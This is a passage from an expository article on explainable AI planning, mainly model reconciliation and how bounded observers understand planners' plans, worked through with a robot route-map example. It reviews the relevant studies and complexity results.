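# Explaining AI Plans to People with Limited Planning Ability

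## What does a planning system have to explain, and to whom?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a sequence of actions before carrying any of them out. A planner is a program that takes a description of a task and returns a list of steps that completes it. Engineers now use planners in warehouses, energy grids, air traffic control and search and rescue. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) describes the need to explain planners' output as one of the major challenges for planning researchers.

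A planner can compare far more courses of action than the people around it can, so it often produces plans they would not have picked. Explainable planning is the study of what the system should then tell them. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, set out an early agenda for the field and observe that somebody who asks for an explanation thinks the system has knowledge that she lacks. That knowledge may be a fact about the task, or it may be a conclusion that follows from facts she already has, in which case more facts may not help her.

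### Tasks, plans and costs

A planning model describes a task by its starting state, its goal, and the available actions with their effects and costs. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses the standard form throughout. In this form, a state is a list of the facts that hold at some moment, and any fact missing from the list is false. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out. It also has effects, which make some facts true and others false, and a cost greater than zero.

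A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the goal is true after the last action. The goal usually specifies only a few facts about the final state. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest possible cost. Several plans can be optimal. Optimality also depends on the planning model, so changing the cost of one action can make an optimal plan suboptimal.

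The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A robot has to travel from S to G over one-way roads. Three plans reach the goal, one through A, one through D, and one through B and then C. The model contains seven actions, one for each road. For example, "Drive from S to A" requires the robot to be at S, makes "the robot is at S" false and "the robot is at A" true, and has a cost of 1.

| Route | Cost of each road | Total |
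|---|---|---|
| S-A-G | 1 + 9 | 10 |
| S-D-G | 6 + 4 | 10 |
| S-B-C-G | 4 + 2 + 2 | 8 |

The robot takes S-B-C-G, the only optimal plan. Somebody glancing at the map could easily expect a different route, because the road to A has by far the lowest cost of the roads out of S, and the robot's route uses three roads while the others use two.

### "Why this plan and not that one?"

An observer is a person who sees the system's plan and tries to make sense of it. She judges the plan against her mental model, which is the planning model she believes the system is using. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish this model from her picture of what she could do herself. She may know that she cannot carry a refrigerator upstairs but believe, rightly or wrongly, that the robot can. In their account, people ask for explanations when behaviour departs from their mental model, whether or not the behaviour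 is good. Their example is a toddler who makes the optimal move in a chess game, which baffles the adults because it does not fit what they believe about toddlers. Explicability is their term for how closely a plan matches what the observer expects, and they score it by the distance between the plan and the nearest plan she expected.

The foil is the plan she had in mind instead. In their survey of the field, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) point out that a foil need not be a complete plan. If she asks "Why not S-A-G?", the foil is that one plan. If she asks "Why does the route avoid D?", it is the set of all plans that pass through D. If she asks only "Why this route?", the foil is unstated and could be any other plan. Sarwar, who works on hybrid systems (ones that mix discrete actions with continuously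 changing quantities), handles eight kinds of question, including requests to replace one action with another, ban an action, or delay it until after a given time. Each lets a user describe an alternative without writing it out.

A question of the form "why this and not that?" is contrastive. Fox and colleagues argue that a plain "why did you do that?" is often a contrastive question with the second half left out, especially when the plan is short enough to take in. With a long plan, the asker may not see what a step is for. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It had to make the change then because the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure by the evening peak.

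We know less about how common contrastive questions are in practice than the literature suggests. In *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) list "Why would you do this rather than that?" among the questions that users ask most, but they offer this as their own opinion and not as a count. They are more convincing when they distinguish describing how a plan works from explaining why the planner suggested it, which are easy to confuse. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) goes further and requires that users be able to state the alternative explicitly, because answering "why A rather than B?" usually means producing a hypothetical plan that includes B and leaves out A.

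According to Fox and colleagues, an adequate answer normally shows a flaw in the alternative plan. Showing that the chosen plan is no worse would usually be enough too. Either way, the system has to know which measure the asker cares about. S-A-G has a higher cost than the robot's route (10 against 8) but uses fewer roads (2 against 3). An observer who thinks the robot is minimising the number of roads has a false belief about the task in the sense used here, because costs are part of the planning model. An observer who knows what the robot minimises but wishes it minimised something else disagrees with the objective, and explaining the plan will not settle that disagreement.

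### Two ways of being puzzled

Chakraborti and colleagues treat planning as a function that takes a task and a property the solution must have, such as optimality, and returns a plan. In their account, an observer can fail to arrive at the system's plan in two ways. She may have false beliefs, so that she applies the same function to a different task. Or she may have true beliefs but apply a weaker function, so that she cannot work out what follows from them.

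A person may question a plan because of a false belief. For example, a passenger in a delivery van may wonder why the driver has left the main road because she thinks it is open, but it closed that morning. The driver can explain the detour in one sentence by telling her that the road is closed.

Now suppose that no road is closed. The passenger has an accurate map and the full list of ten addresses. The van drives past one of them and comes back to it an hour later. She already knows every relevant fact, so reading her the map again would not help. Ten stops allow 3,628,800 different orders, and she cannot compare them all in her head to see that the van's order is the shortest. This is an inferential gap, a difference between what the system and the observer can work out from the same planning model.

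Both kinds of puzzlement can lead observers to ask the same question about the robot. One observer asks "why not through A?" because she believes that the road from A to G costs much less than 9. Another has all seven costs right but asks because the road from S to A costs only 1 and she has not looked beyond it. Model reconciliation, the best-known method in the field, explains a plan by correcting beliefs like the first observer's, but the second observer has no such belief to correct. One person can have both problems at once, and Chakraborti and colleagues trace an end user's need for explanation to the two together. They note that a user with the right model and the planner's reasoning ability would need no explanation.

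Much formal theory assumes that the inferential gap does not exist, which makes the gap easy to overlook. Most formal models of decision-making treat the decision maker as knowing everything that follows from what she accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls this assumption logical omniscience. The statistician Leonard Savage noted in 1967 that it has an odd consequence. Someone asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

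### Bounded rationality

The idea that people reason well within limits, and that a theory of choice should include those limits, comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) proposed replacing the "global rationality" of economic theory, in which a person knows her options, can trace their consequences and picks the best, with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people really have. Simon's chooser may consider only some of the available options. She may also sort outcomes coarsely, into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, like a house seller who has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price, and stop searching once she finds something good enough. Simon later called this satisficing. It can greatly reduce the amount of search. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each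 player, allow about 10²⁴ sequences, and a procedure of this kind reduced the number worth examining to fewer than 100 in each of two positions. He acknowledged that he drew these simplifications from common experience and not from measurement, though his later paper *From substantive to procedural rationality* cited studies of expert chess players, who seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes two reasonable ways to cope with a problem too big to solve. One is to find the best answer to a simplified version of it, and the other is to find a good enough answer to a version that keeps more of the detail.

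Simon's short definition of bounded rationality, in *Rationality, bounded* (2008), includes limits "of both knowledge and computational capacity", so it covers both kinds of puzzled observer. The term "bounded observer" is narrower and means someone who searches only some of the possible plans, or judges them imperfectly, whatever she knows. For example, she may know the true costs on the robot's map but consider only routes with two roads. She finds S-A-G and S-D-G tied at 10 and, although her facts and arithmetic are correct, cannot see why the robot takes neither. Researchers have since built formal models of such limits.

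### Who is asking, and why the planner's working seldom helps

Chakraborti and colleagues sort the people who want explanations by role. End users live or work with the plan, and include a robot's human teammates and people who use a planner to help them make their own decisions. Domain designers write the planning model but may have no idea how planners search. Algorithm designers build the planner itself and may know nothing about the task it is used for.

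Teammates meet the same system repeatedly, unlike other users, such as a stranger who crosses the robot's path once. Sreedharan and colleagues expect teammates to need less explanation as their mental models improve and their trust grows, much as people who have worked together for years stop having to explain themselves to each other.

Domain designers are an awkward case for any theory that attributes all puzzlement to false beliefs, because they wrote the model themselves. If the planner reports that the task has no solution, the designer may have failed to foresee a consequence of her own description, or she may equally have written something she did not mean. In their summary table, Chakraborti and colleagues mark model reconciliation as not applicable to designers. This exclusion is not strict, since later in the same survey they describe a tool that adapts the method for designers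 who cannot tell why their model has no solutions.

The most literal explanation of a plan would be a record of how the planner found it. For the robot, a simple search that always extends the shortest partial route would leave this trace: from S, reach A at 1, B at 4 and D at 6; extend A and reach G at 10; extend B and reach C at 6; extend D and reach G at 10 again; extend C and reach G at 8; stop. On a map with seven roads this is readable, and it contains the answer to "why not through A?" But the trace is organized by the order of the search rather than by what a person asks, and it grows with every partial plan the planner tries, of which there can be millions in a realistic task.

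An explanation also has to use vocabulary that suits the user. Many planners choose their next step by estimating the remaining distance to the goal, which they compute from a simplified version of the task. Fox and colleagues consider such terms wrong for talking to a user, and they don't count a comparison of two of these estimates as an explanation unless somebody translates it into a quantity the user cares about. An answer can also avoid technical terms and still be uninformative, such as "Because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of nearly every step in nearly every plan.

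Formal proofs that a plan is optimal have a similar problem. Sreedharan and colleagues remark that such certificates may suit another program, which can check gigabits of supporting detail, but not a person. Someone debugging the planner is more patient, having already accepted the need to work with the system's internals. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues accordingly mark explanations of the algorithm as useful only to algorithm designers, and assign explanations in terms of the task to end users and domain designers. This division is their judgement and not an experimental finding, but a warehouse worker would probably find an explanation of the task more useful than the search log.

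An explanation in terms of the task can still require a lot of reasoning from its audience. An observer who is told that the road from A to G costs 9 has to add the cost of 1 for the road before it, notice the route through B and C, add up that route's cost, and compare the totals. Sreedharan and colleagues require, among other things, that an explanation not depend on unreasonable powers of inference in the person who receives it. The reasoning is manageable with three routes but would be a heavy burden with the van's ten stops.

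## How does model reconciliation explain a plan, and does it help people?

Model reconciliation keeps the system's plan and corrects the observer's mental model until the plan is optimal in that model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method in response to earlier systems that justified a plan using only their own model. The paper calls this kind of explanation a "soliloquy". It may help an engineer who knows the system's model well, but it is little help to someone who understands the task differently.

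### Two models and a set of corrections

The method takes the system's planning model, the observer's mental model, and a plan that is optimal in the system's model. Chakraborti and colleagues write each model as a list of statements, one for each starting fact, goal fact, precondition, effect and cost. The observer's misunderstanding is then the set of statements on which the two lists differ. They can differ on any kind of statement, including the goal. In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) extend the method to explanations that include the goals of the system's designers, which may differ from the user's.

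A correction brings the observer's mental model closer to the system's model by adding one statement that the system's model contains or deleting one that it lacks. The system therefore cannot tell the observer anything that its own model contradicts. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) points out that the system's model may still be wrong about the world. The basic definition also assumes that the system knows the mental model exactly, which it seldom does.

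Call the system's plan π and the mental model after the corrections U. Write cost(π, U) for the cost of π in U, counting it as infinite if π does not reach the goal there, and best(U) for the lowest cost of any plan in U. The corrections explain the plan if

cost(π, U) = best(U).

The definition requires π to be optimal, not just valid, because an unstated foil could be any other plan, including a lower-cost one. When the observer names a foil, π only has to be valid in U and have a lower cost there than the foil.

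The 2017 definition is looser in that any corrections that narrow the gap between cost(π, U) and best(U) count as an explanation. Those that close the gap are called "complete". In the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues require every explanation to close the gap.

### Four explanations of one route

Suppose the observer watching the robot on the one-way roads is wrong about three of the seven costs. She believes A-G costs 5 (actually 9), S-D costs 3 (actually 6) and D-G costs 20 (actually 4). By her figures, S-A-G costs 6, S-B-C-G costs 8 and S-D-G costs 23, so she expects the robot to go through A.

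The robot can make or withhold each of the three corrections, which gives eight possible mental models:

| Costs corrected | S-A-G | S-D-G | S-B-C-G | Robot's route optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 23 | 8 | No |
| A-G | 10 | 23 | 8 | Yes |
| S-D | 6 | 26 | 8 | No |
| D-G | 6 | 7 | 8 | No |
| A-G and S-D | 10 | 26 | 8 | Yes |
| A-G and D-G | 10 | 7 | 8 | No |
| S-D and D-G | 6 | 10 | 8 | No |
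| All three | 10 | 10 | 8 | Yes |

(Strictly, the 2017 encoding needs two edits to correct a cost, one to delete the old figure and one to add the new one. Treating the pair as a single correction is simpler and leaves the comparison between explanations unchanged.)

Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation. A *plan patch explanation* corrects all of the observer's mistakes about the actions in the plan, and no others. It is easy to compute, but it does not guarantee that the plan will look optimal, because the observer may also be wrong about the alternatives. In this example, she already has the right costs for all three roads on the robot's route, so the plan patch is empty and she still believes that S-A-G would save 2. In other cases, a plan patch can include unnecessary corrections.

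A *model patch explanation* lists every difference between the two models, so here it has three corrections. It makes the observer's mental model identical to the system's, which guarantees that the plan is optimal in her model and that no further correction could change this. It is also easy to compute. But a realistic model may differ from hers in many ways unrelated to the plan, and she would have to hear all of them.

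A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the mental model. On this map it is the correction to A-G alone, after which the three routes cost 10, 23 and 8 in the observer's model. She still has two wrong beliefs about the route through D, but together they are harmless because she believes D-G costs so much that her error about S-D doesn't matter. If she then learns from a road sign that D-G really costs 4, S-D-G will seem to cost 7, and the robot's route will look like a mistake again. Although everything she has heard is true, she will understand the plan less well than she did before she saw the sign.

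A *minimally monotonic explanation* prevents this. It is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal however many further true corrections the observer receives. Here it consists of the corrections to A-G and S-D. With both, S-D-G seems to cost 26, and if she later learns the truth about D-G, that cost only falls to 10. No smaller set would work. Without the correction to A-G she would still prefer S-A-G, and with that correction alone, the road sign would make the plan seem suboptimal again. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a doctor who tells a patient less than she would tell a colleague, but needs to avoid saying things that will seem wrong once the patient knows more.

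On the route map, the monotonic explanation consists of the minimally complete one plus some extra detail, but this is not true in general. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the difference with Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Their observer knows none of this and expects the robot to pick up a block, move and put the block down, so the tucking step puzzles her. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will think the plan lacks a step, because she does not know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

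Their monotonic explanation has two parts: tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso. It leaves out that moving requires a tucked arm, which was the whole of the shorter explanation. But there can be more than one smallest monotonic explanation. The system could instead say that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso. This is just as short and meets the same definition, and a system that had already given the shorter explanation would need to add only one sentence.

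### Searching through models

An ordinary planner searches through states of the world. To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues search through mental models instead:

1. Put the observer's present mental model in a queue, with an empty list of corrections.
2. Take out the model that has received the fewest corrections.
3. Run a planner to find the lowest cost of any plan in that model. If the system's plan has that cost, stop and return the list of corrections.
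4. Otherwise, make one new model for each permitted correction that remains, add those that the search has not already examined to the queue, and go back to step 2.

The search takes models from the queue in order of size, so the first success is a smallest explanation. Among models of the same size, it first tries corrections to actions that appear in either the system's plan or the plan that currently looks best to the observer, which can save a lot of work. On the route map, those plans are S-B-C-G and S-A-G, and the only mistake on either route concerns A-G, so the search tries that correction first and finishes after checking two models.

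The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting with the system's model and putting back the observer's mistakes to find the largest set that does no harm. On the route map, putting back "A-G costs 5" makes S-A-G cost 6, and putting back "S-D costs 3" makes S-D-G cost 7. Either route would beat the robot's, which costs 8, so both mistakes are harmful. Putting back "D-G costs 20" does no harm. The search discards every larger set that contains a harmful mistake, even if another mistake would cancel it out, because a later correction might remove that other mistake. The largest harmless set therefore contains only the mistake about D-G, and the explanation corrects the mistakes about A-G and S-D.

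Chakraborti and colleagues timed both searches on three standard test domains, which involve stacking blocks, delivering goods and operating a rover. No people took part; instead, the researchers simulated an observer by deleting preconditions and effects at random from a copy of each model. In the block-stacking tasks, with ten deletions, a minimally complete explanation needed two or three corrections and a monotonic one needed three to five. In the delivery tasks, with five deletions, both kinds needed four or five corrections, so the searches saved little over listing all the differences.

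The running time grows quickly with the number of differences. In one block-stacking problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and about 1.9 hours with ten. Finding a monotonic explanation usually took longer, up to about 18 minutes in block-stacking tasks where finding a minimally complete one took at most about two minutes. Step 3 takes most of the time because it solves a whole planning problem for every model it examines.

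The researchers therefore tried replacing step 3 with three checks that take less computation. First, the plan must work in the corrected model. Second, either the plan must have a lower cost than it had in the original mental model, or the plan the observer expected must no longer work. Third, every action in the plan must achieve something that a later action or the goal needs. Passing these checks does not guarantee that the plan is optimal. In two of the delivery problems, the faster version returned three corrections where the exact search returned five. The exact search finds the smallest complete explanation, so the three corrections cannot have been complete.

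These checks also fail on the route map, for a different reason. The robot's route costs 8 in all eight models, and S-A-G remains drivable whatever it costs, so the second check never passes, even when the robot has corrected all three mistakes. The checks suit false beliefs about what actions require and do, the kind the researchers tested, better than false beliefs about costs.

### Where the observer has to plan

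The method assumes in two places that the observer plans optimally. The search uses an optimal plan in her mental model to predict what she expects before the explanation. Afterwards, the method treats her as satisfied if cost(π, U) = best(U). A planner can check whether this condition holds in the model, but the result applies to a person only if she can also find an optimal plan in the corrected model.

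Chakraborti and colleagues explicitly assume that the human has the same planning capability as the planner, and they leave observers with different cognitive abilities to future work. This is a strong assumption, because it means that only the length of an explanation makes it harder for the person to process. Sreedharan and colleagues use the number of corrections as a first approximation of that difficulty. By this measure, being told that A-G costs 9 is equally hard to process whether the map has three routes or three million. Model reconciliation gives an empty explanation to an observer who has no false beliefs.

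In a footnote, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the assumption. The system could accept a plan whose cost is within some margin of the best, or it could compare the plan with a limited number of good alternatives that the observer might think of. In the route map example, the observer initially believes that the robot's route costs 2 more than the best one. With a margin of 3, she would need no explanation, even though she can see a route that seems to cost less. A margin therefore represents an observer who accepts plans that seem worse than the best, which is not quite the same as one who cannot search very far.

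### How hard short explanations are to compute

The system can easily produce an explanation by listing every difference between the two models, but finding a short one can be very hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) study the problem of deciding, given the two models, the plan and a number k, whether some set of exactly k corrections makes the plan optimal in the mental model. They prove that, for tasks in which the optimal plan is the shortest, this problem is complete for a complexity class called Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p").

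The better-known class NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer, given the right evidence. "Is there a plan shorter than this one?" is such a problem here, since the shorter plan is itself the evidence. Explanations are harder to check, because even after somebody proposes k corrections, a checker must still establish that *every* shorter sequence of actions fails in the corrected model. The full question is whether there exists a set of corrections that makes all shorter sequences fail. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that fit this pattern of one "there exists" followed by one "for all". A problem is complete for the class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

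Sreedharan and colleagues show that the problem belongs to the class by translating it into a logical formula in which one group of variables records the chosen corrections and another describes the possible shorter plans. They show that it is as hard as any problem in the class by turning an arbitrary formula of this type into a pair of planning models that differ only in their starting states. Choosing corrections then amounts to choosing values for the "there exists" variables, and a shorter plan amounts to values for the "for all" variables that make the formula false. An explanation of the right size therefore exists exactly when the formula is true. The problem is at least as hard when actions can have different costs, because equal costs are a special case.

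This puts explanation between two familiar planning problems in difficulty, assuming that certain complexity classes are distinct, as researchers believe. Deciding whether a task has any plan at all is harder. Deciding whether it has a plan no longer than one already written out is easier, but still NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in all cases. The observer faces a problem close to this easier one after hearing an explanation, because she has to rule out every shorter plan to satisfy herself that the given plan is optimal. Although these are worst-case results about computers, and people can solve many small instances by looking at a map, they suggest that the observer's share of the work is not trivial.

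Sreedharan and colleagues also show why the system cannot simplify the task by first convincing the observer that the plan works and then separately addressing whether it is the best. Suppose she thinks a step will fail because some condition does not hold. The system might be able to tell her that the step does not need the condition, or that an earlier step brings it about. Either correction would convince her that the plan works. But if she learns that the earlier step brings about the condition, she might think of a shortcut that uses other actions she misunderstands, and the system would then have to explain why the shortcut fails. The best way to show that a plan works therefore depends on which alternatives the observer will compare it with.

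Better algorithms may still make typical cases manageable. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) report in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most existing methods still search blindly through the possible sets of corrections. One of their two alternatives recasts the task as a contest in which a "leader" proposes an explanation and a "follower" checks whether it is valid, so that existing solvers for such contests can handle it. This could reduce the system's work, but the observer would still have to reason about the same corrected model.

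### Do people explain plans this way?

The main experiments with people use a mock search-and-rescue operation. A robot inside a damaged building knows which corridors are open, while a commander outside has an older map. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), subtitled *An Empirical Study*, describes two experiments in this setting. The same researchers published these experiments again in 2019 under the same title, adding explicit hypotheses, so the two papers are one body of evidence.

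In one experiment, participants played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map with the plan on it, beside a teammate's faulty map, and marked changes on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Twelve people who received only those instructions mostly marked all the differences, which is a model patch. Another ten, who had to use as little information as they thought necessary, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Plan patches were unpopular.

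This supports the theory less than it might seem to. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that they prompted participants to annotate differences between the maps, so the experiment could not show that people would choose such corrections unprompted. They also expected participants to leave out irrelevant details without being told to, but participants did not, possibly because the maps differed in so few places that marking everything took little effort.

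Participants agreed more readily that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added explanations in their own words in the additional comments. Some compared the cost of the plan with the costs of the alternatives. Besides correcting the teammate's map, they did some of his reasoning for him, which model reconciliation does not do.

In theory, two explanations are equally good if they are equally short and both make the plan optimal. Suppose an observer wrongly thinks that a lorry needs a full tank before it leaves the depot, and does not know that the loading crew refuels it. The system could correct either mistake. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) used cargo transport plans to study how people choose between explanations that are equivalent in theory. According to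 Sreedharan and colleagues, participants tended to prefer explanations about the effects of actions, such as the refuelling in the lorry example.

The VizXP framework presents corrections as pictures. Its developers compared it with a text version in a user study and concluded that the pictures worked better. Like the cargo study, this is useful evidence about how to communicate a correction, but neither study was designed to measure how much planning people can do once they understand it.

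### Do the explanations help?

The other search-and-rescue experiment comes closest to answering this. Its 27 participants played the commander and each saw 12 maps. The robot showed them a route on each map, and they had to say whether it was optimal or only good enough to reach the goal. They could first ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or they could pass. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting a route that did not work, although all the routes worked. Participants received $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score.

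On six of the maps, the robot always showed its own optimal plan, and participants who asked for an explanation received a plan patch, a model patch or a minimally complete explanation, chosen at random. On the other maps, it sometimes showed a plan that already looked optimal on the participant's map, or a compromise between that plan and its own optimal one. Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study.

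The result is encouraging, but the scoring made it easier to achieve than it sounds. After a model patch or a minimally complete explanation of the robot's optimal plan, "optimal" was always the right answer, so someone who simply trusted the robot would have scored as well as someone who checked every route. Scores could distinguish the two only after plan patches, on the few maps where the patch did not establish optimality (the paper gives both four and five out of 12). Participants did well on those maps too, which suggests that at least some of them were comparing routes. The main analysis excludes everyone who did not ask for an explanation, on the grounds that they may have pictured the map differently.

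The tasks were also small. In the cases Chakraborti and colleagues tabulate, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5, and the minimal explanations contained an average of 2.5 corrections. Participants had the route drawn on a map and few corrections to take in, so they could look for a better path by eye. The experiment shows that people can use corrections when the remaining planning is easy, but it hardly tests whether they could do so with a ten-stop delivery round.

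Model reconciliation predicts that an observer should ask for an explanation whenever the plan is suboptimal in her mental model, and should not need one otherwise. But Chakraborti and colleagues found that people failed to ask in about 40% of the cases where they should have, and asked about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their own map. Limited planning ability could explain both results. People who overlook a better route see nothing to ask about, while people who can't rule one out may ask even when none exists. The researchers think the missing questions were most likely due to limits on people's ability to reason and a limitation of the method.

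Participants may have had other reasons for not asking questions. They lost points for asking, which discouraged questions, while the threatened penalty encouraged caution. They also knew that the robot's map might differ from theirs, so a strange route did not have to surprise them. The request rates are also questionable, because the 2018 paper counts 382 cases in which a plan required an explanation, but 27 people looking at 12 maps each can produce only 324 cases in total. Neither experiment measured how well participants could plan. But if limited planning ability caused even some of the missing questions, it was already affecting people on maps where they could see the whole task at once.

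## What goes wrong when the observer cannot find the best plan?

Model reconciliation assumes that the observer can draw any conclusion a planner could draw from the corrected mental model. But on a hard task, she may have a completely accurate mental model and still be unable to tell whether the system's plan is the best one.

### The missing condition

In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues state the inferential gap formally. Write M for a planning model, τ (the Greek letter tau) for the property that the plan must have, which here is optimality, A for the planner's reasoning and H for the observer's. In slightly simplified notation, there is a gap when

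A: M, τ → π, but H: M, τ ↛ π.

The planner and the observer start from the same model, but only the planner derives the plan π from it. This difference can arise without either of them holding a false belief.

Model reconciliation looks for corrections that turn the observer's mental model into a model U for which

A: U, τ → π.

This condition accounts for the observer's beliefs, because U is her model, but not for her reasoning. The explanation works on her only if H derives π from U. Unless the observer reasons as well as the planner, as the original work assumed, we can't be sure that H will do so whenever A does. The same assumption appears in the survey's general account of explanation, in which the person asking should be able to run A and verify that her foil fails or is no better.

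Chakraborti and colleagues use the term "inference reconciliation" for closing the gap itself by giving the observer something that lets H reach π. The two broad methods they describe are letting her ask specific questions about the plan and simplifying the model.

The gap can remain after the observer's false beliefs are corrected. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling. At first, users mostly asked about the planning model to check that it was correct. Once they understood and trusted it, they were more likely to ask what a particular action was for, or what the alternatives were. This is an observation from one project, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect if correcting people's beliefs removed only some of their reasons for asking.

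### "Perfectly rational (super-)humans"

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) classifies research on making an agent's behaviour understandable to people who watch it. It lists the observer's computational capability among the things an agent has to model, alongside her beliefs about the agent's goals and actions. It notes that there had been "surprisingly little work" on this capability, and acknowledges that almost all the related work, including some by the same researchers, had assumed "perfectly rational (super-)humans".

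They mention two partial exceptions. One group modelled the observer as noisily rational, meaning that she tends to favour better plans but sometimes picks worse ones. Others learned a model of the observer from people's reactions to a robot's behaviour. Such a model probably reflects people's limits, but it doesn't represent those limits separately from people's beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues also suggest modelling a person who can look only a certain number of steps ahead.

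The 2020 survey reported that some versions of model reconciliation had begun to allow for limited observers, mainly by explaining plans in simpler models. In 2021, Krarup and colleagues still criticized the related work on explicable plans for not seriously addressing the case in which the planner and the user share a model but the plan is too complicated for the user to understand easily or quickly.

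### What a successful explanation still guarantees

Part of the method's guarantee still holds when the observer is not perfectly rational. This claim is derived from the definition of an explanation, not taken from a published result.

Let K be the set of plans that the observer considers. Suppose that she can tell whether each of them works in U and can add up its cost correctly. If the explanation has succeeded, the system's plan has the lowest cost of any plan in U. So for every working plan k in K,

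cost(π, U) = best(U) ≤ cost(k, U).

She can never find a foil that costs less than the system's plan, no matter how many plans K contains.

Limited search alone therefore cannot give her a valid objection, but it can leave her suspecting that a plan she has not considered is better. Or she may find no better plan and conclude that none exists. That conclusion is true but unjustified, because she would also have found nothing better if the plan were suboptimal and K contained none of the plans that beat it.

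Suppose that, for the van with ten stops, exactly one of the other 3,628,799 orders is shorter than the driver's, and the passenger checks 1,000 of them at random. Her chance of finding the shorter one is about 1 in 3,600, so if she doesn't find it, she has learned almost nothing about whether the driver's order is the best. She may still be sensible to accept his order if she has good reason to trust the route planner, but her justification is then that trust rather than the explanation.

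The guarantee holds only if the observer compares complete plans, does the arithmetic correctly, and holds the beliefs in U. If she misunderstands a correction, her beliefs differ from U, and she may find a foil that costs less according to her own beliefs.

### Four failures on the route map

The robot's map has three routes from S to G. S-A-G and S-D-G cost 10 each, and S-B-C-G, which the robot takes, costs 8.

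**Puzzlement with nothing to correct.** The observer from the earlier example has all seven road costs right but looks only one step ahead. She expects the robot to take the road to A, which costs only 1, but it goes to B. Her mental model is the same as the system's, so the search for an explanation stops at the first model it examines and returns an empty list. The method also wrongly predicts that she expected S-B-C-G. The system therefore cannot detect that she is puzzled and has no explanation to give her if she asks.

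She needs to know that the route through A costs 10 in total. The planning model does not list this total, which follows from two road costs that she already has right. Reminding her that A-G costs 9 might be enough, but the method does not count a reminder as an explanation, because it neither adds a statement to her model nor deletes one.

This observer doesn't contradict the guarantee, because she has compared only first steps, not complete plans. If she added 1 and 9, she would no longer object. Her surprise may also fade as the robot drives on. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that behaviour can seem inexplicable at first and make sense after a few more actions, partly because observers plan imperfectly. Here, the only road from B leads to C, and the only road from C leads to G, so nothing after the first move will surprise her.

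**Acceptance of a worse plan.** Another observer considers only plans with two actions. A navigation program proposes S-D-G, which costs 10. She finds that S-A-G costs the same and accepts the proposal as optimal, although the three-action plan S-B-C-G costs 8. If the program had proposed S-B-C-G, she would have added up its cost and accepted that too. Her acceptance is therefore little evidence that a proposal is the best available.

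Model reconciliation would not itself justify S-D-G, since no set of true corrections can make that route optimal. The danger arises when people are relied on to check a planner that does not guarantee optimal plans, and such planners are in common use. Krarup and colleagues ran one on 12 standard test problems, then had it solve each problem again with added constraints that a user's question might impose, such as replacing one action with another. A constraint only removes options, so it can never improve on an optimal plan. Yet on the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals. In one case, the original plan lasted about 256 units of time, and a randomly generated constraint led to a plan about 85 units shorter. An observer who saw only the original plan and had time to think of only a few alternatives could easily have approved it.

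Adding a fourth route to the map, S-E-F-H-G, gives an example of a correction the observer does not need. Its roads cost 2, 2, 1 and 7, for a total of 12. The observer believes the last road, H-G, costs 1 but is right about everything else.

| Route | True cost | Cost in her mental model |
|---|---|---|
| S-A-G | 10 | 10 |
| S-D-G | 10 | 10 |
| S-B-C-G | 8 | 8 |
| S-E-F-H-G | 12 | 6 |

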